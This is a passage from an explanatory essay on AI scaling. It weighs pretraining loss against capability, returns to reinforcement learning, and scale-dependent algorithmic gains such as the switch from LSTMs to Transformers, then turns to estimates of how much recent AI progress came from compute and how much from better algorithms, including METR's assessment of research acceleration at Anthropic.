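The obvious objection to Ord is that people pay for what a model can do rather than for its lower loss, and a small fall in loss may make something new possible. Ord accepts this and grants that financial returns could outpace costs, as Altman expects.

Arithmetic makes the reply plausible. Loss is an average per token, so small differences compound over a long passage. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.91 and another 0.76, and both split text into the same tokens. Over 100 tokens the difference adds up to 15, so the better model gives the actual passage a probability e¹⁵, or about three million, times as high.

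CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made the same point in an older projection based on spending. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its computer programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. By extrapolation, a billion dollars would raise the share to 80% and a trillion dollars to 90%. The returns diminish steeply. But if a project needs ten such programs to all work, and their failures are independent, its chance of success rises from about 1% to 6%, 11% and 35% across the four budgets. A customer might see the cheapest model as useless for the project and the most expensive one as worth trying.

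The projection also went out of date quickly. By the time CSET wrote, record pass rates had already exceeded all of these figures because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

### OpenAI's loss levels

Nobody outside the leading laboratories could check the reply against those laboratories' best models until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements and argued that the pace of progress in prediction is key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that the measurements cover 13 models and use code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The news site overfeed.news gives the main loss levels in its summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The right-hand column of the table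 converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, e^(−loss).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

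OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had failed. From there to the level of new mathematics, the loss fell by only 16%, which supports the idea that small falls in loss can matter a great deal.

They don't show that the fall in loss was responsible, however. The model at 0.76 also benefited from several years' work on reinforcement learning and on reasoning before answering, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, began to rise almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when laboratories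 turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling much faster but the Capabilities Index didn't break its trend in the same way. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year and, from February, fell by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Not all of that acceleration necessarily came from compute. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so scores on tests that allow long reasoning need not move with the loss. Someone who had only the loss curve would have missed much of the progress before 2026 and might have expected a sharper jump in test scores afterward.

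Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried to separate the two effects in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Ivanov predicted each model's Capabilities Index score from its release date and its base model's loss before any reinforcement learning. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress would have happened with no fall in loss (confidence interval 35% to 75%). The other half accompanied better prediction, a large share given how little loss changes. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

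OpenAI's measurements are also open to doubt. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, partly because newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov found that code, web text and other material gave much the same result for open models, which makes an artifact less likely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures are corrected for this. The company admits that the test set is small.

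Two further gaps matter more for the value of compute. First, the levels were matched to abilities afterward. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is too vague to score easily. Second, OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much compute each step took. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

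### Why particular tasks are harder to predict

Scaling laws work well for loss because loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens. As a model grows, it gets slightly better at predicting some tokens and slightly worse at others, and these variations average out. But a task may depend on very few of those tokens. In a page of mathematics, for example, most words are easy to guess, and the one step that decides whether the proof works barely affects the average.

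A model can give the right answer more probability without ranking it first. Suppose a model gives the right token 30% and a wrong one 35%. If it always outputs its top choice, it fails. A slightly larger model might give them 34% and 33%. The loss on that token falls only from 1.20 to 1.08, but the answer goes from wrong to right. If the larger model had given them 34% and 36%, the loss would have fallen by the same amount and the answer would still be wrong. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that ordinary scaling laws miss this ranking. They fit a separate law to the ranking and use it to help explain why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

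In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. They therefore replaced the usual fixed formula with a neural network trained to continue each task's curve from its earlier scores and the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. This suggests that performance on individual tasks is somewhat predictable, but the method needs a record of how models have already done on a task, so it offers less help with an ability that no model has shown yet.

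This is compatible with what Kaplan, now at Anthropic, believes, which is that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is a reasonable guide to general strength, but it is a poor way to predict whether the next model will be able to do a particular job.

### Returns to test-time compute and reinforcement learning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both showed roughly straight lines with compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord took them as another case in which steady gains required exponentially rising inputs.

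For test-time compute, a simple model explains why such a line might appear. Suppose a system can try a problem many times and recognize a correct answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts solve the problem about 10% of the time, a hundred attempts 63%, and a thousand almost always. Extra attempts at a single problem help a lot at first and then stop helping. But an exam contains problems of varying difficulty. If about as many problems have a 1% chance of success per attempt as have a 0.1% chance, each tenfold increase in attempts solves another batch of similar size, and the total score rises with the logarithm of compute. Long reasoning is more than repeated guessing, so this is only part of the explanation, and the o1 chart is weak evidence for a general law.

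Researchers have studied reinforcement learning more carefully. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on it, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practiced mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they gave the model 1,000 problems it hadn't practiced, let it try each one 16 times, and recorded the pass rate, R. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

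R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In a made-up example with a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, the pass rate is 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and just under 60% at a hundred times C_mid. The first two tenfold increases each add about 16 points, and the third adds about 3.

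The returns are therefore close to logarithmic over the middle of the curve and worse than logarithmic near the top. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and the results up to 100,000 hours stayed close to the extrapolation.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears late, beyond the budget of most training runs, and that before then a plain logarithmic law fits about as well as a curve that includes the plateau. Extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. Doubling is a small step on a logarithmic scale, so this only weakly supports forecasts for many times more compute. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, treating logarithmic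 returns as the goal.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 100,000 chip-hours on it for its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain. The next tenfold increase would have required about 38% of the pretraining compute, and the one after that nearly four times the pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Developers can't repeat the early gains from this stage with as little compute.

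A larger model raised the ceiling, and so did some changes of method that needed almost no extra compute. When Khatri and colleagues made the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precise, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curves, no amount of extra training would have taken the less precise version that far. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings, so they would have been the wrong ones to scale up.

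## Can more hardware replace better algorithms?

Outside machine learning, computer scientists know many problems for which extra hardware is a poor substitute for a better algorithm. In 3-SAT, for example, the input is a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to find values that meet all the conditions. Exhaustive search, which tries every combination, takes up to 2ⁿ steps. A computer that can run 10¹⁸ steps can therefore handle about 60 variables. A computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only about 70, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

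How well more hardware can make up for a worse algorithm depends on what the better algorithm improves. If it makes each step twice as fast, anyone with the old program can keep up by buying a second computer. But if it reduces the number of steps, the hardware needed to keep up can grow with the size of the problem. For example, exhaustive search over n binary variables takes about 2^n steps. To match a method that takes 2^(n/2) steps, it needs about a thousand times the hardware for 20 variables and about a billion billion times the hardware for 120 variables, which the new method can handle in about 10¹⁸ steps.

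In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps. The o(n) means that the exponent eventually stays below any fixed fraction of n, however small. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no such algorithms exist. A computer had checked OpenAI's proof step by step, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation doesn't mean that computers can now solve large 3-SAT problems quickly. For example, an exponent of 100n/log₂n would count as o(n), but it is larger than n until n passes 2¹⁰⁰, so exhaustive search would still be faster for any problem a computer could store.

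### Shifting the curve or tilting it

A similar distinction applies to language models. A model's loss above the lowest achievable level falls roughly as a power of compute, so it plots as a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Epoch AI explains that a better method can shift that line sideways or make it steeper.

When an algorithmic improvement shifts the scaling curve sideways, the new method needs a fixed fraction of the old method's compute, whatever the size of the model. More hardware can replace such an improvement at a fixed multiple of the price. Effective compute is a good measure in this case.

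A better algorithm is harder to match with more hardware when it makes loss fall faster as compute grows. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a and C is compute in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. To match a new model that used C, the old method needs C^(b/a), which is C^(b/a − 1) times as much compute, and this multiple grows with C.

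The table compares the two cases with invented numbers. One new method is five times as efficient as the old one at every scale. The other has an exponent 25% larger than the old method's and matches its performance at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Multiple the old method needs, constant gain | Multiple the old method needs, larger exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 5 | 1 |
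| 10²⁰ | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10²² | 5 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 | 32 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 | 100 |

A company that lacked the first method could still match a 10²⁶ FLOP model by using five times as much compute. Without the second method, it would need 10²⁸ FLOP, more than ten times the largest training run so far. The second method looks useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a laboratory that tested both on small models would probably keep the first, which saves less compute at large scale.

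Improvements like the second are scale-dependent innovations, because their benefit grows with the compute used. Sometimes no amount of compute can make up for a weaker method. In the reinforcement learning runs of Khatri and colleagues, for example, the less precise version had a lower performance ceiling.

### Taking the innovations out one at a time

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of past models and estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that came from many gains that are the same at every model size, researchers should be able to find most of it in a small model.

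In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments to the parameters made almost no difference. Newer activation functions (the simple curves a layer applies to its sums) and newer ways to mark the order of the tokens helped a little. Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, and a better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, helped more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

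The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the change from an older kind of network to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9-fold when they combined the changes. Published estimates for changes they didn't test multiply this by about 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76-fold and leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

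### LSTMs against Transformers

The older kind of network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which many language models used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the rest.

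The LSTM and Transformer lines had different slopes, so the gap in compute widened closer to the floor. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the estimated gap is about 77-fold.

The team also built a "retro" Transformer, with early versions of four components that researchers have improved since 2017. Its line was almost parallel to the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements gave a constant gain, which a developer could have matched with more chips. This fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues that the exponent comes largely from the text, at least when one ordinary Transformer replaces another. The change of architecture, however, gave a gain that grew, which counts against Ord's view that better algorithms don't change the shape of the curve.

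The other scale-dependent innovation is the switch from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues used algebra instead of experiments to calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following the earlier advice, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct. The waste is negligible at the small sizes OpenAI had tested and grows at larger ones. They also assumed that developers followed OpenAI's advice first and then Chinchilla's, but for many models nobody outside the company that built them knows which advice it followed.

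Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and compared the total with the earlier estimate. The factors multiply, so the shares here are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the 22,000-fold estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 59% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 | 13% |
| Innovations with a constant benefit | 2.6 | 9% |
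| Unexplained | 6.5 | 19% |

The first three rows multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the efficiency gains mostly to many incremental changes. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for the components they tested.

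If these estimates are right, much of measured algorithmic progress depends on compute. A developer who kept training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law implies over the same period. The leading laboratories gained far more because they kept moving to scales where the Transformer's advantage was larger. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore rise smoothly as compute grows steadily, even in years with few new inventions.

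The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that activate only some of their parameters. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

Comparing a new method with a recent one removes most of this effect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies make roughly this comparison, and gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Last year's method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had used the new method with last year's compute, the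 old method would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. So most of the improvement in the example would have happened without the bigger training run.

### Five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM in these experiments took less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, while the 352-fold figure applies to a scale about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI discussed an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and gave a figure of more than 20,000-fold, and called the extrapolation heroic. Small errors in a slope become large over such a distance. An advantage that grows as C^0.3, where C is compute, increases 32-fold over five orders of magnitude, but with an exponent of 0.375 it increases 75-fold. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and found that the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of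 the gain they could explain. But this check wouldn't detect a change in slope beyond the range they tested.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, people long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues themselves couldn't get SGD to work well with larger batches.

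They also didn't test the effect of better data. Epoch AI suspects that it explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress, because developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew. Scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain that improvement.

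Some other results support a difference in slope. The Transformers' exponent, 0.093, is close to what another team got with similar methods, and a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. However, two older comparisons of architectures found little difference in exponents. The Transformer's advantage probably grew with scale, but the 352-fold figure could be wrong by a large factor. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may depend on scale differently.

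FLOP counts don't reflect some improvements. FlashAttention, which organizes the Transformer's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data, cuts training time and energy use without changing the number of operations. Normalization gave only a modest gain in the ablations, but it also makes training less likely to fail, which matters a great deal for runs that take months.

### Compute for testing ideas

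Laboratories use compute to run known methods, but they also use a lot of it to find new ones. Researchers train many experimental models to see which ideas work, and most of those models never become products.

Scale-dependent innovations make these experiments more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might hurt small models but help large ones. A laboratory with few chips would test them only on small models and reject them. If many such algorithms exist, that counts against Sutskever's view that fairly small experiments can show that a new idea works.

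Compute can now also help find better algorithms. The 3-SAT algorithms are an example, and Genewein and colleagues list them among the results that today's leading models can produce only with a great deal of money and computation.

A simple model treats research labor and research compute as two inputs:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that AI progress needs both research labor, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that an idea is of little use until an experiment has tested it, and that a laboratory gains little from chips for experiments if it has no ideas to test.

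In this model, doubling labor alone speeds up progress 1.46-fold, because 2^0.55 is 1.46. Doubling research compute alone speeds it up 1.37-fold, and doubling both doubles the speed. A laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, but it needs disproportionately more. Doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times the labor if compute stays fixed, or 4.7 times the compute if labor stays fixed.

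The formula probably overstates how easy substitution is at the extremes. It implies that a laboratory with a thousandth of the compute could keep its pace by using about 285 times as much research labor. But some experiments have a minimum size, and no amount of research labor can make up for not running them.

Labor in this sense can grow through faster work as well as more hiring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speedup by comparing two situations. The company either has its current AI, or has no AI but technical staff who get four hours of work done in every hour, whether they are coding, thinking or in meetings. If the company would be equally happy with either, AI is speeding up its labor fourfold.

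### How much did AI speed up Anthropic?

The model became important in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

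The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold, while including unreleased models raises it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

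Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its team found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that the redacted parts include the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

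Cotra uses a model like Greenblatt's to work out what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before. For example, if better methods had contributed half of the earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the speedup in methods at two- to threefold.

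Finding those methods takes research compute as well as labor. If the two matter equally, the speedup in finding methods is the square root of the labor speedup, so AI has to make labor roughly four to nine times faster to find methods two to three times faster. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the labor speedup needed. Cotra guesses that the speedup needed by now is about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

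This calculation assumes that Anthropic didn't also speed up the growth of its research compute. Tadepalli thinks it probably did. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but the compute used to train finished models is different from the compute researchers use for experiments.

Tadepalli's argument is about incentives. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They now have K times as many ideas ready to test, which makes each extra chip for experiments more valuable. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, the formula implies that it should increase its research compute K-fold too. Software progress then rises by

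K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the increase comes from AI and 45% from the extra compute. Tadepalli gets AI's share to under half by applying that split to METR's 80%, which gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, leaving 20% for everything else. The extra compute also means that AI can double software progress by making researchers twice as productive, instead of the 3.5 times that would otherwise be needed.

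Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which weakens the argument. Anthropic certainly had the money. Josh You of Epoch AI writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers more than research. To explain an acceleration, research compute would also have to have grown faster than before, because a laboratory needs steadily growing inputs just to keep its old pace as good ideas get harder to find.

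The price of chips may not be constant either, because Anthropic has to buy more in a tight market or divert them from customers and training. Suppose the cost of an additional chip rises 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles. Then a company whose researchers became twice as productive would want only about 23% more research compute, and AI would account for about 80% of the combined effect of AI and the added compute. That is a steep rise in cost, and a more moderate one would put AI's share between Tadepalli's figure and METR's.

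Part of the dispute may be about what "due to AI" means. It is fair to credit AI with the whole effect, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute if AI had never sped up the researchers. It is also fair to credit the compute, because when K equals 2, progress doubles, but the same AI without the extra compute would have raised it only 1.46-fold. METR's figure can be right as an account of what started the acceleration, while Tadepalli's is more useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if research compute stopped growing.

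Better data on how laboratories allocate their compute could settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making this information public and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. To test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders would need to know how the share of compute used for research has changed since before the acceleration began.

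### When one can stand in for the other

More hardware can replace a better algorithm when the algorithm reduces the compute needed by a constant factor and someone can afford the extra chips. Most refinements to the Transformer seem to be of this kind. Adding hardware works much less well when the better method improves faster with compute, because matching it takes more and more extra hardware. It doesn't work at all when the old method no longer improves with more compute.

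Better algorithms can also replace hardware, especially for a developer who only wants to match what others have already achieved. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, is an extreme case. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the language model BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But this reduction depended on the compute already used to train BERT.

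Getting ahead with less hardware is harder. Epoch AI describes three options for laboratories with fewer chips: invent better methods faster than their rivals, copy their rivals' methods, or train on the output of their rivals' models. Only the first could take them past the leaders, and all three work only if they help the smaller laboratory more than the larger one. If a new method makes everyone ten times as efficient, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips is still ten times behind.

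Scale-dependent innovations widen the gap. In the invented table above, the method with the larger exponent multiplies effective compute by 32 for a laboratory that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP and by 100 for one that trains with 10²⁶. Once both adopt the method, the second laboratory's lead in effective compute grows from a factor of 100 to more than 300.

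## How much of recent AI progress came from compute and how much from algorithms?

Researchers usually answer this by dividing up the growth in effective compute. Because physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, ordinary percentages don't work. Suppose compute grows 4.3-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 12.9-fold. Extra compute alone would have given 4.3-fold growth and better algorithms alone threefold, and those numbers don't add up to 12.9. Their logarithms do add up:

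log₁₀ 12.9 = log₁₀ 4.3 + log₁₀ 3

1.11 = 0.63 + 0.48

Compute therefore accounts for 0.63 of the 1.11, or 57% of the growth, and algorithms for the other 43%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, compute's share is about 45%.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute's share if compute grows 4.3-fold a year | Compute's share if compute only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 68% | 50% |
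| 3-fold | 57% | 39% |
| 6-fold | 45% | 28% |
| 10-fold | 39% | 23% |

The last column matters because 4.3-fold is the trend across notable models since 2010, and a single company may have scaled much faster or slower. The shares also describe effective compute, and they apply to capability only if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, whether it comes from more compute or better algorithms.

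### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. They also collected more than 200 results from language models on standard test texts and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and token counts for more each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to three. Their interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold a year down to 1.8-fold. Over that range, compute's share of progress rises from 47% to 71%.

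This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it excludes the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. It also includes at least one gain that developers can't repeat, the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats as the correction of a mistake.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) brings the estimate closer to the present and replaces loss with capability. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a model from 2022 and one from 2025 have often taken no useful test in common. The paper gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, using models that took overlapping sets of tests. It then describes each model with a simple equation:

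capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. Once k is known, subtracting the effect of compute from each model's score shows how fast b has risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's plain-language account of the same work, reports that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

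The answer depends heavily on k, the number of points gained from ten times the compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b rises by 8 points in a year. If k is 10, the better method is worth 10^0.8, or about 6, times the compute. If k is 16, the same 8 points are worth only about 3 times the compute, and if k is 5, they are worth about 40 times. The paper estimated k from 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama family.

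*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes this thin base. It also points to an appendix where the Rosetta Stone paper compares models of similar capability directly, without the equation. Those comparisons gave reductions in compute from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the Rosetta Stone paper calls the method quite unreliable. The estimates from its main method also span a very wide range. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but the 45% share that follows from it is only a rough estimate.

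### Catching up with an old level

MIRI's own estimate is much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year. It is based on models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's figures for their training compute, and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, MIRI took every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The line for a score of 20, for example, starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and falls 8.6-fold a year.

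The estimates vary widely by score level. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell about 30,000-fold. The median across levels is 16-fold, and an average that gives more weight to levels with more data is 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. After considering other evidence, MIRI estimates 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

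The line for a score of 45 shows how such numbers can arise. The first model on it is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used much less. Anthropic's training method was already more efficient than xAI's, but because the models were released about a week apart, the difference between the two companies appears on the line as rapid progress.

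One commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove the whole result. When the analyst excluded those two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter then accepted that the claim was wrong, though the size of the drop still suggests that the average is fragile.

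Other problems remain. The method always selects the model with the lowest compute, so it also selects models whose compute was underestimated, and an early version with a few such errors gave 200-fold. Newer models may have had more practice on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. The analysis also doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. A reader of the post noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning switched on and 41 without, with the same training compute.

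But a comparison that doesn't depend on fitting lines also gives a fast rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year. The commenter agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. The analyst forecast that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take 20 times less compute, and the commenter forecast about 13 times less.

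None of these numbers belongs in the table above, because they measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it for the first time. Developers can distill a larger model, or have it write and filter training text. They already know the goal is achievable, so they don't have to use compute to find out, and sometimes they know roughly how the first company did it. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so if it stopped adding compute, it couldn't expect its best model to improve as much as it would with 16 times more.

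Dividing progress between compute and algorithms requires knowing the frontier rate, which is how much better this year's methods make the best model a company can build with a given amount of compute. This rate is harder to observe because it requires a comparison with a model nobody trained, one that uses last year's methods and this year's compute. Frontier progress could be slower than catching up, for the reasons above. It could also matter more than it appears to, because where extra compute brings very little improvement, a better method may be the only affordable way to improve the model.

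Falling prices for using models also suggest lower rates. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which MIRI cites, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. Restricting the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware left a drop of about threefold a year attributable to algorithms. This is the cost of running models rather than training them, so it can't refute the higher figures, but MIRI considers it a small reason to lower them.

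### Data counts as an algorithm

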